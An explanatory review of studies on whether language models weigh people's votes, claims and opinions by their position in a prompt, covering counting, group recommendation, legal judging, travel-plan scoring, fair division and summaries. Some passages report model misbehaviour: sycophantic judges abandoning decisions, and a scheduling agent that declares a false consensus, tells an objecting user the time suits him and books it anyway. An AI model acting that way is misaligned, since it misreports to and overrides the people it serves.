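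Opinions can cluster by department, age or reply time, and a list of real people may well be sorted by one of these, though rarely by opinion itself. If a company lists its engineers before its sales staff and the two departments disagree, the prompt comes close to one of the block patterns.

### Longer answers and better instructions

A higher token limit helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B finish counting but did little to reduce its bias against texts at the end. Chen and colleagues had limited each response to 20,000 tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, which allows only ten tokens per text. When they raised the limit to 100,000, the share of runs without a valid answer fell from 33.7% to 1.1%. Accuracy among valid answers barely changed, from 75.5% to 74.2%, and the gap between the best and worst orders was still 50 points, down from 61.7.

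Three changes to the prompt did no better. The first was a warning that no subset or sample of the texts could settle the answer. The second also added advice to work in batches and sum the batch totals. In the third, the model wrote its own instructions before it saw the texts. Gaps of 42.6 to 74.1 points remained across three models.

The instructions that the models wrote for themselves lowered overall accuracy for all three models. All 270 sets written by Qwen3.6-35B-A3B asked for only the final answer and prohibited intermediate calculations, even though such calculations help when counting to 2,000.

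### What the models wrote while counting

The model's written reasoning (its reasoning trace) suggests how the errors arose. Chen and colleagues read all 222 traces that ended in a valid but wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mainly went through consecutive texts from the start of the list and typically stopped within the first 200.

Some models then extrapolated from part of the list. In a list with the majority at the edges, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b went through the 550 people at the start, saw that text 551 was a place, and guessed that the remaining 1,450 texts were places too, although the last 550 were people. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B counted "the" in 25 tweets, all from the minority block, noted that the word is common in English, and gave the minority's label. DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 500 texts, saw that the labels alternated, checked the last hundred and declared a tie, missing the 200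 surplus texts in the middle. In a similar list of maths problems, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved several problems from the surplus block and got answers that broke the alternation, but still declared a tie.

These shortcuts depend partly on how neat the lists are. Strict alternation can lead a model to assume that the pattern continues, but real opinions would rarely alternate so regularly. A model could still stop early on a list with no pattern.

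An automatic count covered both correct and incorrect answers. In 671 of the 822 valid runs by the four models with usable traces, fewer than a quarter of the texts' numbers appeared in the reasoning. The numbers of the first 200 or so texts appeared most often, and later ones appeared less and less, apart from peaks at multiples of 50 and a slight recovery near the end.

A model can mention every text and still count incorrectly. With the output limit raised to 100,000 tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mentioned all 2,000 texts in 117 runs, up from 18, but gave the wrong answer in more than a fifth of those 117. A model can also take in a text without mentioning it, so traces are weak evidence about what happens inside the network.

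Chen and colleagues looked for a more direct measure in three models, using a method called Input × Gradient. It estimates how strongly the model's preference for one label over the other responds to a small change in each token's numerical representation. They multiplied this sensitivity by the representation, took the size of the result, averaged it over the tokens in each text, and scaled the average so that a score of 1 means an equal share.

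Much of the middle of the list scored below 1 in all three models. For Google's two Gemma models, scores rose most strongly near the end, and the models were more accurate when the majority came last than when it was in the middle. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B-Instruct put most weight on the beginning. On the two tasks in this comparison, it was right 100% of the time when the majority came first and almost never when it was in the middle or last.

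The match between scores and errors is suggestive but incomplete. On the maths and word-counting tasks, Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed a similar emphasis on early texts, yet its accuracy varied much less with order. The scores describe where the answer is sensitive to the input but do not establish that uneven sensitivity causes the errors.

### From texts to ballots

The majority-label experiment is a stricter test of anonymity than most votes would be. If each text stands for one person's statement, the models plainly failed it. But a model reading 2,000 texts has to interpret and count them at the same time, and the length of the list encourages it to take shortcuts. Neither difficulty arises with three colleagues who have stated their votes. The results show that language models don't automatically give every entry equal weight, but they don't measure how often Carla loses influence by being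 third on a list of three.

Group recommendation comes closer to voting, because the preferences are explicit. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, generated 1,000 fictitious groups of two, four or eight people who had rated between 5 and 50 items. Four small language models then applied a named rule to each group's ratings:

- Additive Utilitarian picks the item with the highest total rating.
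- Approval Voting picks the item with the most ratings above a threshold.
- Least Misery picks the item whose lowest rating is highest.
- Most Pleasure picks the item with the highest single rating.

Microsoft's Phi-4, the largest of the four models, applied the rules correctly 83% of the time, compared with 73% for Mistral and 56% each for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Phi-4 was almost perfect with up to 80 ratings, such as eight people rating ten items, but its accuracy declined beyond that.

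Waterschoot and colleagues also tested whether the arrangement of the ratings mattered. They gave Phi-4 the groups with 50 items in three layouts.

| People | Ratings | Grouped by item | Grouped by person | Plain table with a row per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 74% | 59% | 58% |
| 4 | 200 | 53% | 24% | 45% |
| 8 | 400 | 40% | 16% | 40% |

All four rules work item by item, so the numbers that the model must add or compare are next to each other when the prompt is grouped by item, but scattered when it is grouped by person. Unfortunately, people naturally group such prompts by person, writing first what Ana wants, then what Ben wants, then what Carla wants.

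This is a test of layout, not a permutation test. It shows that the same preferences can lead to different decisions when a prompt arranges them differently, but it doesn't show whether the person at the top of the list had more influence than the person at the bottom. The difficulty also wasn't fixed, since Phi-4's accuracy on the 50-item groups rose from 57% to 85% when the prompt included three worked examples.

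The scoring could also hide an order effect. When several items tied for first place, Waterschoot and colleagues accepted any answer that included at least one of them. This is sensible for a recommender, since a group can only watch one film at a time. But if items 1 and 3 tie and the model always returns whichever is listed first, it gets full marks even though its choice depended on list order.

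Such ties were common. When eight people rate 50 items at random on a scale up to 10, more than half the items should get a 10 from at least one person, and all of these tie under Most Pleasure. A model that ignored the ratings and always returned the first item would be right more than half the time. This probably helps explain why Most Pleasure had the highest accuracy of the four rules, at 82%. The correct lists of winners contained 2.87 items on average, while Llama 3.1 returned 1.56. It must have left out many tied winners, and the accuracy score doesn't show whether it left them out because of their position in the list.

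Newer models do much better on small cases. In a separate part of the study of two users and five options, Du told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus to apply either Additive Utilitarian or Least Misery to 250 profiles. They chose the right option in all 1,500 trials. Du didn't permute the people or the options, but the result limits how large an order effect could be. The ratings were random, so the right option could fall anywhere in the list and suit either person better. A strong bias towards one position, among the people or the options, would therefore have produced errors. Every profile had a single winner under each rule, so a model could not have favoured a position by choosing between tied right answers.

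Du found that these models' answers changed from run to run with prompts that named no rule. So for two people with numerical ratings, the instability seems to come from the models' freedom to choose a rule, not from an inability to count. Order could also affect decisions most when the models have that freedom.

None of these experiments tests every possible order of a list of three to ten people with explicit votes. The closest test uses words and numbers instead of people. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *On the Brittleness of LLMs*, asked seven models whether a given word or number belonged to a short list, using 22 sets of four elements in every possible order. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered that "East" is not among Hearts, Clubs and Spades, but answered incorrectly when Spades and Clubs were swapped.

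The models were right 98.6% of the time on average, and only a few percent of the questions received different answers when the list was reordered. That share is higher than the error rate because a four-element list has 24 orders, and one wrong answer among them makes the question count as inconsistent. The models were older and mostly small, and finding a word is easier than weighing votes, but the test shows that order can matter even in a short list.

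### Letting code do the counting

If a model can't count votes reliably, a program can count them instead. *Counting Votes with Multisets* (2026) describes vote-counting methods in terms of multisets, collections that record how many times each ballot occurs but not in what order. A program built this way therefore gives the same result whatever order the ballots are in.

Ordinary code doesn't always have this property. Python's built-in `max` function returns the first of any values tied for largest, so a carelessly written program breaks ties by list order, just as a language model might. Some rules depend on order by design, such as those in which people take turns choosing.

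When people express their wishes in words, something has to read them before a program can count them. In *Oolong*, a set of test questions about long collections of text, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) describe an obvious way to split such work, in which a model labels each item separately and a program adds up the labels. They found that the models' main difficulty was finding and combining the relevant information, not labelling it. Splitting the work this way should therefore remove the main difficulty. It should also remove the order effect, because the model sees each item without its position in the list.

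A model that can run code will not necessarily work this way. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored the whole prompt in a programming environment, where a model could write code to inspect it and, in some versions, send pieces of it to further model calls. On 50 questions from *Oolong*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 44 without help, 36 with code alone, and between 56 and 58 when it could also send pieces to other calls. Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 36 without help, 43.5 with code alone, and 48 with both code and calls.

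With so few questions, a difference of eight points could easily be chance. But it makes sense that code alone would help little, because a program can tally labels but can't judge what a sentence means. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the items mattered. Chen and colleagues suggest separating the reading from the counting as a remedy, but they didn't test it, so it is still unknown whether this removes the order effect in practice. For explicit ballots, though, a properly written program would give the same count in any order.

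With this method, a model would read each of the three colleagues' messages separately. It would turn "Ana would love Thai" into a vote for Thai, and a program would count the votes and report 2 to 1. The method works less well when one person's wish refers to another's, as when Carla writes that she is happy with whatever Ben wants.

Having a program do the arithmetic leaves open which rule it should apply. In *Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), code computes what six rules would recommend, and a language model then predicts how fair, satisfying and agreeable the group would find each result. The system recommends the result with the best predicted score. The model still reads a table of the group's ratings before making its predictions, so the order of people in that table could still affect them.

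## Swap tests on people's claims: disputes and plans for several people

Testers can present the same people's claims in a different order and see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, they usually can't say which decision was the mistake, because most disputes and shared plans have no answer that everyone accepts. A majority count does have a right answer, so an order effect in a counting test shows up as an error.

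### Two parties before a judge

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave LLM judges fifteen real legal appeals, five each from the US Courts of Appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. In every case, at least one of the human judges had disagreed with the majority about who should win.

Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments, covering both sides of every case. Twenty judges (models of different sizes, allowed different amounts of reasoning) then read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each party. They had to decide the case as a court in its country would and name the winner. The advocates wrote without seeing the other side's argument, so the arguments made equal sense in either order.

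Suttle and Lillis ran the swap test on the trials that had set OpenAI's GPT-4o against its newer GPT-5.1. They reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, then asked each judge again. GPT-5.1 usually won these trials, so a judge had good reason to choose the same party both times. More evenly matched arguments might well produce more flips, but the test didn't include any.

The decision changed in 11.2% to 57.8% of trials, depending on the judge. The table shows seven of the twenty judges. The published proportions are consistent with 116 trials, each judged in both orders, and the direction of the flips can be calculated from those proportions. A flip "to the first" means the judge chose whichever party came first both times.

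| Judge | Flip rate | Decisions won by the first party | Flips to the first | Flips to the second | Consistency without arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 11.2% | 51.3% | 8 | 5 | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17.2% | 50.9% | 11 | 9 | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 18.1% | 43.5% | 3 | 18 | 97% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24.1% | 56.9% | 22 | 6 | 88% |
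| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 25.9% | 40.5% | 4 | 26 | 94% |
| Magistral Small | 37.9% | 40.5% | 11 | 33 | 71% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 57.8% | 51.3% | 35 | 32 | 72% |

GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, often changed its decision when the parties swapped places, but it showed little preference for either position. In 49 of 116 trials it chose the same party in both orders. In 35 it chose whichever party came first, and in 32 whichever came second. The first party therefore won 49 + 70 = 119 of the 232 decisions. The decision changed with the order in 67 trials, slightly more than the half expected if the model chose at random.

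In Suttle and Lillis's main experiment, the same judge, GPT-5-nano, was the least affected by which model had written the arguments. But when it read a single argument, for the side it had previously decided against, it switched to that side in 82% of trials. Since it was easy to persuade, the arguments' source probably mattered little because GPT-5-nano couldn't tell which of two opposing arguments was stronger, rather than because it judged independently.

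Other judges clearly favoured one position. Mistral Small had the strongest preference, with the first party winning only 35.3% of decisions. In about 32% of its trials, swapping the order changed the decision so that whichever party came second won both times, compared with 3% for the party that came first. The favoured position varied between judges, even within a model family. With reasoning switched on, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B favoured the second party, while the smaller Qwen3-8B favoured the first, which won 57.8% of its decisions.

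Seven of the twenty judges had a statistically significant lean by Suttle and Lillis's test. They also count Gemini, but its first-party share of 51.3% shows no lean. The test probably understates the problem because it treats every decision as a separate coin toss, when only the flips show which way a judge leans. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057), but 18 of its 21 flips favoured the second party. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance less than once in 600 tries. These odds are rough, because the 116 trials draw on just fifteen cases and so aren't fully independent.

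Swapping the parties in a two-party dispute can't separate anonymity from neutrality, because each party is both a person with a claim and one of the two possible answers. The swap changes both which argument the judge reads last and which answer comes second. A tester could separate these effects by keeping the arguments in place and reversing only the names in the final question.

### How much of the flipping was chance?

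To check that order was responsible, Suttle and Lillis also asked the judges to decide the cases without any arguments. The last column of the table gives each judge's consistency, the share of its answers that matched its most common answer for the case, which ranged from 71% to 97%. They conclude that, for almost all the judges, reversing the order caused substantially more variation than they found without arguments.

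The two figures aren't directly comparable, however, because two runs can disagree more often than single answers differ from the usual one. GPT-5.1 with low reasoning had a consistency of 89%, so 11% of its answers differed from the usual one. If it gave its usual answer 89% of the time in every case, two independent runs would disagree with probability 2 × 0.89 × 0.11, or 19.6%. If it was evenly split on a few cases and perfectly consistent on the rest, they would disagree only 11% of the time. Its flip rate of 13.8% lies between these values, so chance alone might explain it.

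The same conversion leaves the conclusion uncertain for five of the twenty judges, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Magistral Small, but supports it for several others. Two runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would disagree at most 5.8% of the time, far less than its flip rate of 18.1%. For GPT-5-nano, the maximum is 40.3%, compared with a flip rate of 57.8%.

A prompt without arguments is also a different prompt, so it doesn't show how often the decision would change if the same prompt were repeated. Adding two good arguments on opposite sides could turn an easy case into a close one and make the decision more variable, even in a fixed order. The flips that went mostly in one direction are stronger evidence of an order effect, because chance alone would produce flips in both directions equally often.

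### One plan for several people

Unlike the outcome of a dispute with a winner and a loser, a plan can partly satisfy everyone. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how LLM judges score a single travel plan for two, three, five or eight people with different budgets, diets, interests and physical limits. They used five real requests to prepare 60 plans of low, medium or high quality, covering all four group sizes.

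They then wrote 55 new versions of each plan, five for each of eleven kinds of rewrite, without changing the itinerary or how well it met anyone's needs. Some rewrites changed the order in which the travellers appeared in the plan, while others changed its headings, wording or layout. Three judges, all run at temperature zero, scored every version from 1 to 10 and scored the original five times as a baseline for repeated scoring.

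One plan, for a weekend trip from Xiamen to Fuzhou, covered a photographer first, then a traveller with limited mobility, then one who wanted to see popular sights on a tight schedule. When the third traveller's section moved to the front, the plan's score from Google's Gemini 3 Flash rose from 3.5 to 5.5. Gemini gave identical scores to identical inputs, so the rise was not random variation. A rival plan that Gemini scored at 4.5 would have beaten the original version but lost to the reordered one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored five orders of the same plan between 3.5 and 8.3, but its scores also varied when the input stayed the same.

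These are extreme cases. Across all the rewrites of medium- and high-quality plans, the variance of the scores rose from 0.59 with two people to 1.10 with eight. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that larger groups make judges less stable. But the variance between exact repeats also rose, from 0.22 to 0.42, so the rewrites caused about 2.6 times as much variance as repetition at both group sizes. For low-quality plans, the variance across rewrites fell as groups grew, probably because the scores were already near the bottom of the scale.

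The combined figures cover changes in wording, emphasis and format as well as order. The next table separates some of these changes and gives the variance of the scores, averaged over the three judges and all quality levels.

| What changed in the plan | 3 people | 5 people | 8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (exact repeat) | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Order of the sections about each person | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
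| Order of people in the summary of who is satisfied | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Order of names beside a shared benefit | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Spacing, bullet style and emphasis | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| All eleven kinds of rewrite | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Reordering the sections about each person produced more variance than repetition at every group size. With eight people, the excess was 0.85 − 0.34 = 0.51, or a standard deviation of about 0.7 points on the ten-point scale. Changes to spacing and bullets serve as a control because they have nothing to do with people. With five people, however, these changes moved the scores more than any of the three changes of order. The evidence for an effect specific to the order of people therefore comes mainly from the eight-person plans, and to a lesser extent from the three-person ones. Each figure covers only fifteen plans, so small differences between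 rows are uncertain.

The order that Zheng and colleagues varied is also unusual. They rearranged the plan's discussion of the travellers and left the travellers' original requests unchanged. The results show that a judge's score can depend on which traveller is discussed first in the plan. They don't show that a traveller gains by making the first request.

### Errors about satisfaction and drifting weights

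A judge that gives a plan one overall score has to estimate how well the plan serves each person and also decide how much each person counts. Zheng and colleagues use a formula to separate errors in these two steps. Let *u*ᵢ be person *i*'s true satisfaction and *w*ᵢ the weight that person should have, with all the weights adding up to 1. The ideal score is the weighted average Σ *w*ᵢ*u*ᵢ. The judge's actual score is

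*R* = Σ (*w*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ)(*u*ᵢ + *δ*ᵢ) + *ε*.

Here *δ*ᵢ is the judge's error about person *i*'s satisfaction, *η*ᵢ is the drift in that person's weight, and *ε* is any remaining noise. The drifts add up to zero, because extra weight for one person must come from someone else.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla plan a trip, and their true satisfaction with the plan is 9, 6 and 3. With equal weights, the ideal score is 6. If the judge overestimates Carla's satisfaction by one point, the score rises by a third of a point. If it instead moves 0.1 of the weight from Carla to Ana, the score rises by 0.1 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, even though the judge assessed everyone's satisfaction correctly. If all three were equally satisfied, moving weight between them would not change the score.

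If the errors average zero and the three kinds of error are independent, as are the satisfaction errors for different people, the variance of the score is

Σ *w*ᵢ²σ²(*δ*ᵢ) + Var(Σ *η*ᵢ*u*ᵢ) + Σ σ²(*η*ᵢ)σ²(*δ*ᵢ) + σ²(*ε*).

The first term comes from errors about satisfaction, and the second from drifting weights. The third is the interaction between them. If everyone's weight is equally prone to drift, and no pair of weights is more closely linked than any other, the second term equals

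*n*²/(*n* − 1) × σ²(*η*) × *V*,

where *n* is the number of people and *V* is the variance of their satisfaction levels.

Suppose the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point for each person's satisfaction and 0.1 for each weight. For the trip, the first term is 3 × (1/3)² × 1² = 0.33. The three satisfaction levels have a variance of 6, so the second term is 4.5 × 0.01 × 6 = 0.27. The interaction adds 3 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.03, for a total of 0.63, excluding any remaining noise.

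If a plan instead leaves the three people with satisfaction levels of 7, 6 and 5, the ideal score is still 6, but *V* falls to 0.67 and the second term to 0.03. Drifting weights therefore do the most damage when a plan pleases some people and disappoints others, which is also when the choice of weights matters most to them.

The factor *n*²/(*n* − 1) rises from 4 for two people to 9.1 for eight, but larger groups don't necessarily have less stable scores. Individual weights are smaller in a larger group, so they may also drift by smaller amounts. If the weights are about equal and each drifts by a fixed percentage, the second term shrinks in proportion to 1/(*n* − 1).

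To measure the drift, Zheng and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash to state a satisfaction level and a weight for each person. The requests were the same in every version of a plan, so the weights should have been too. The table shows one of the more extreme cases, a plan for five people.

| Person | Satisfaction | Average weight across versions | Weight in this version | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
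| 1 | 8 | 0.126 | 0.100 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.139 | 0.100 | −0.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.228 | 0.300 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.251 | 0.300 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.255 | 0.200 | −0.33 |

In this version, Gemini shifted weight from three fairly satisfied people to two dissatisfied ones. The score was 3.7. With the average weights and the same satisfaction levels, it would have been about 4.4.

Such cases were not typical. The relative drift in the weights rose from 5.0% with two people to 10.6% with eight, but this drift explained only 1.9% to 7.4% of the variance in the scores. Most of the instability came from the satisfaction estimates. These figures are for explicit weights. When the model gives only an overall score, its implicit weights could drift more or less.

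Fixing the weights still reduced the variance across rewrites. With eight people, the variance was 0.96 when Gemini chose the weights and 0.72 when Zheng and colleagues applied equal weights to the same satisfaction estimates. Their own method, DecomPR, sets the weights before the judge sees any plan and gives more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. A separate call then assesses the plan for each person.

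Unequal weights of this kind are compatible with anonymity. If Ana and Carla exchanged requests, they would exchange weights too, and the result would stay the same. This holds only if the order of the requests doesn't affect the step that reads them all and sets the weights. The experiment didn't test that condition.

### Reordering the people themselves

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) provides a more direct test. It asked four models from 2024 for the fairest way to divide several items among people who valued them differently. In one problem, three people had to share four items. Each row below shows what the items are worth to one person.

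| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Second person | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Third person | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

In 77 of 100 runs, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave item 2 to the first person, item 3 to the second, and items 1 and 4 to the third, leaving them with values of 47, 48 and 43. When Hosseini and Khanna shuffled the three people but kept the items in place, the share of runs with that answer fell by 73 points, to about 4%.

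The same shuffle reduced the share of the original favourite answer by 17 percentage points for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 15 for Meta's Llama 3 70B, both statistically significant changes. The change for GPT-4o was 2 points and could easily have been chance. In a second problem, shuffling the people changed the share by 20 points for Claude and 16 for Llama, but by no more than 2 for the other two models.

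Comparing shares over many runs handles random variation better than comparing single answers. Each version of a problem was run 100 times, and a significance test showed whether the difference in shares was larger than random variation would explain.

One possible cause is that the models let people pick in turn. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models' explanations often described handing out items one at a time to people who valued them highly. In the first problem, the second and third people both value item 3 most. If people pick in the order listed, the first takes item 2, the second takes item 3 and the third takes item 1. If the third person also gets the leftover item 4, the result is Claude's usual answer. If the third person picks first, they take item 3, the second person takes item 1 and the first takes item 2. If the third person again gets item 4, the values are 47, 45 and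 52.

In the second problem, each person has a different favourite item, so the order of picking should matter less. Claude's answers changed much less in this problem than in the first, but Llama's changed about equally in both, so turn-taking can't fully explain the changes.

Shuffling people and items together can hide the effect of order. In the first problem, Claude's top answer lost 73 points when only the order of people changed and 19 when only the order of items changed, but just 1 when both changed. Researchers who shuffled everything at once might have concluded that order made no difference.

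The results measure how often a model repeated one particular division. That rate can fall without the people at the top of the list gaining anything, so the results don't show which place in the list is best. To find out, a tester would put each person in each position equally often and compare the value of what people received in each position.

### Studies that randomise or fix the order

In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) asked models to rank the requests of shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability advocates in eight business decisions. Park ran each decision 50 times per model and randomised the order of the five groups to reduce position effects. The original Llama 3.1 8B put shareholders first in 69% of runs and customers first in 8%. Meta's instruction-tuned version put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

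Randomising the order makes it unlikely that a favoured place on the list caused this difference, but order may still have affected individual rankings. The same data could be used to test this. If place made no difference, the group at the top of the list, whichever it was, would rank first in about 20% of runs. With 400 runs per model, it should be possible to detect a bias of five or six percentage points.

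Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models as assistants shared by several coworkers. Chat interfaces generally have a single channel for "the user", so the team put everyone's labelled messages into one block of text. This puts the coworkers in an order even when they have equal standing or write at the same time. The team varied how they labelled the messages, the number of people, and the tricks some people used to obtain confidential information, but not the order of the users.

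They did test whether a person's title mattered. In one experiment, each user had a numerical authority level, and the models had to prioritize higher levels when instructions conflicted. In some versions, the person with the most junior job title had the highest authority, and the prompt explained that titles didn't count. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while three other models showed no clear change. This tests sensitivity to who people are rather than to their place in the list, but the same prompts would also work for testing order. The authority levels determine whose instructions take priority, so moving a user's message up or down the list should not change the result.

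### When models speak in turn

In all these experiments, reordering left the claims unchanged. But in a discussion where one model speaks for Ana, another for Ben and a third for Carla, later speakers can respond to earlier ones, so changing the speaking order also changes what the models say.

Part of the legal study shows that earlier remarks can strongly affect a model's response. Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. In one version, the judge saw its earlier decision before the argument. In the other, it saw only the facts and the argument.

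| Judge | Changed its decision, earlier answer hidden | Changed its decision, earlier answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19% | 6% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 74% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29% | 88% |

GPT-5.1 was more likely to stand by its earlier decision when it could see it, while the Claude models were much more likely to abandon theirs. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. In a group discussion, a model that behaves like GPT-5.1 could give an early speaker lasting influence, while one that behaves like the Claude models could give more influence to whoever objects last.

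A model can also stick to an early proposal after someone clearly objects. In one of Yang and colleagues' scheduling tests, Llama 3 70B suggested that six people meet on Wednesday at 10:30. Rupert replied that he could only manage 11:00 or 14:00 that day. The model announced a consensus, told Rupert that the time worked for him too, and booked 10:30. Neither this test nor the legal one varied who spoke first, so they show only how a speaking-order effect could arise.

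Whether such an effect fades depends partly on how the group turns its discussion into a decision. In a simple example, 1 means full support for the Thai restaurant and 0 means full support for the Italian one. Ana and Ben privately hold view 1, and Carla holds view 0. The first speaker states their own view, and each later speaker states the midpoint between their own view and the previous speaker's statement.

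If they speak in the order Ana, Ben, Carla, their first statements are 1, 1 and 0.5, with an average of 0.83. If the order is Carla, Ana, Ben, the statements are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, with an average of 0.42. One round of discussion would therefore favour the Thai restaurant in the first order and the Italian in the second. After a second round the averages are 0.69 and 0.64, and with further rounds both approach 0.67, the average of the three private views.

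The last speaker's influence doesn't fade in the same way. Over many rounds, Carla's final statement settles near 0.43 if she always speaks last, and Ben's settles near 0.86 if he does. A group that averages everyone's latest statements would eventually choose Thai in either order, but a group that follows the last speaker could still choose the Italian restaurant.

Real models may not follow this rule, so an experiment would have to rerun the whole discussion in each speaking order. Rearranging the speeches in a finished transcript wouldn't work, because Ben might then answer an objection that Carla hadn't yet made. Each order would also need many runs, since a chance remark early on can change the rest of the discussion.

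## Comparing summaries: whose opinions survive when many are condensed

A group sometimes wants a text instead of a choice, such as a summary of a public consultation or a statement that everyone could sign. The text may not have room for every opinion, and the order of the opinions in the prompt could affect which ones it includes. The flip rate is not very useful here, because two runs of the same prompt rarely produce exactly the same text. Researchers instead score how well the text represents each person or group, then compare the scores across different orders.

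### Measuring representation

The simplest scores count shared words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. Suppose Ana writes, "The office should close on Fridays." The sentence "The office should not close on Fridays" contains all six of her words in order and scores 0.92 out of 1, although it means the opposite. "Staff want a four-day week" is close to her view but scores 0.

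Measures of semantic similarity use a model to turn texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning. Cosine similarity compares the lists for two whole texts, while BERTScore matches each word fragment in one text with the most similar fragment in the other. Both can give a paraphrase a high score, but topic, style and dialect also affect the scores. A sentence about closing on Fridays may therefore score as similar to Ana's whether it supports or opposes closing.

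Another measure, SummaC, estimates whether the source text supports each sentence of the summary. It is better suited to catching false claims than shifts in emphasis. A general sentence that blends several opinions may also score poorly against each one.

People can also rate the summaries themselves. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 participants each wrote an opinion on a public question and then rated how well a summary of other people's opinions reflected their own. Such ratings are expensive, and people may accept a vague text that offends nobody. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that optimising for endorsement in large groups could produce short, bland statements. These would also hide an order effect, because they would represent everyone equally badly.

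The 2025 team used most of these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the rest. Its predictions correlated with the human scores at about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose LLM judge. A single prediction is therefore unreliable, but averaging over hundreds of people removes much of the random error.

### Three dialect groups in one list

*Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization* (Olabisi and Agrawal, 2024) is an early test of order. It used 25 topics with 90 tweets each, split equally among three dialect groups: White-aligned language, African-American English and Hispanic-aligned language. Seven models wrote five-sentence summaries of every topic under four conditions. The tweets were shuffled in one condition. In the other three, they were grouped by dialect, with the groups rotated so that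 each came first once.

Olabisi and Agrawal measured the cosine similarity between a summary and the tweets of each of three groups. The fairness gap is the highest similarity minus the lowest. When BART, a summariser from 2019, received the White-aligned tweets first, the similarities were 0.64 for that group, 0.45 for the Hispanic-aligned group and 0.41 for the African-American English group, a gap of 0.23.

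The last column of the table isolates the effect of a group's position, calculated from the published similarities. It is the group's average similarity when it came first minus its average when it came second or third.

| Model | Gap, White-aligned first | Gap, African-American English first | Gap, Hispanic-aligned first | Gap, shuffled | Gain from coming first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
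| BART | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| LED | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| T5 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| PEGASUS | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | under 0.01 |

Averaged over all seven models, the gap was 0.09 to 0.14 with grouped tweets and 0.04 with shuffled ones. Three older models, PRIMERA, BART and LED, account for much of that difference. Their average gap with grouped tweets was 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the other four. The older models also tend to copy wording from the tweets. In one shuffled list about the Grammy awards, BART's summary opened with the fourth tweet almost word for word, while GPT-3.5 mostly paraphrased.

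For Claude 3 Opus, the newest of the seven models, putting a group's tweets first had almost no effect on how similar the summary was to them. But in all four conditions, its summaries were most similar to the White-aligned tweets and least similar to those in African-American English. Shuffling the tweets can't remove this difference, because it depends on the group and not on its position. Claude might have given less weight to some people's opinions, or a polished summary might just read more like one dialect than another, and cosine similarity can't distinguish between these explanations.

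Ordinary quality scores did not reflect the order effect. The average ROUGE-L score, measured against human-written summaries, stayed between 0.14 and 0.15 in every condition. A summary can be equally fluent and informative whichever group it draws on.

The human-written summaries showed no bias towards any part of the list. But their writers saw the tweets only in shuffled order, and the models showed no such bias with that order either, so the comparison doesn't show how people would handle grouped tweets.

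### What shuffling does and doesn't fix

The same bias can be visible in one list but not in another. Suppose engineers, sales staff and support staff each send three comments to a model that summarises all nine. Each of the first three comments in the list has an 80% chance of appearing in the summary, and each of the others has a 30% chance.

| Order of the nine comments | Engineers' comments in the summary | Sales | Support |
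|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers first, then sales, then support | 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled, averaged over many shuffles | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

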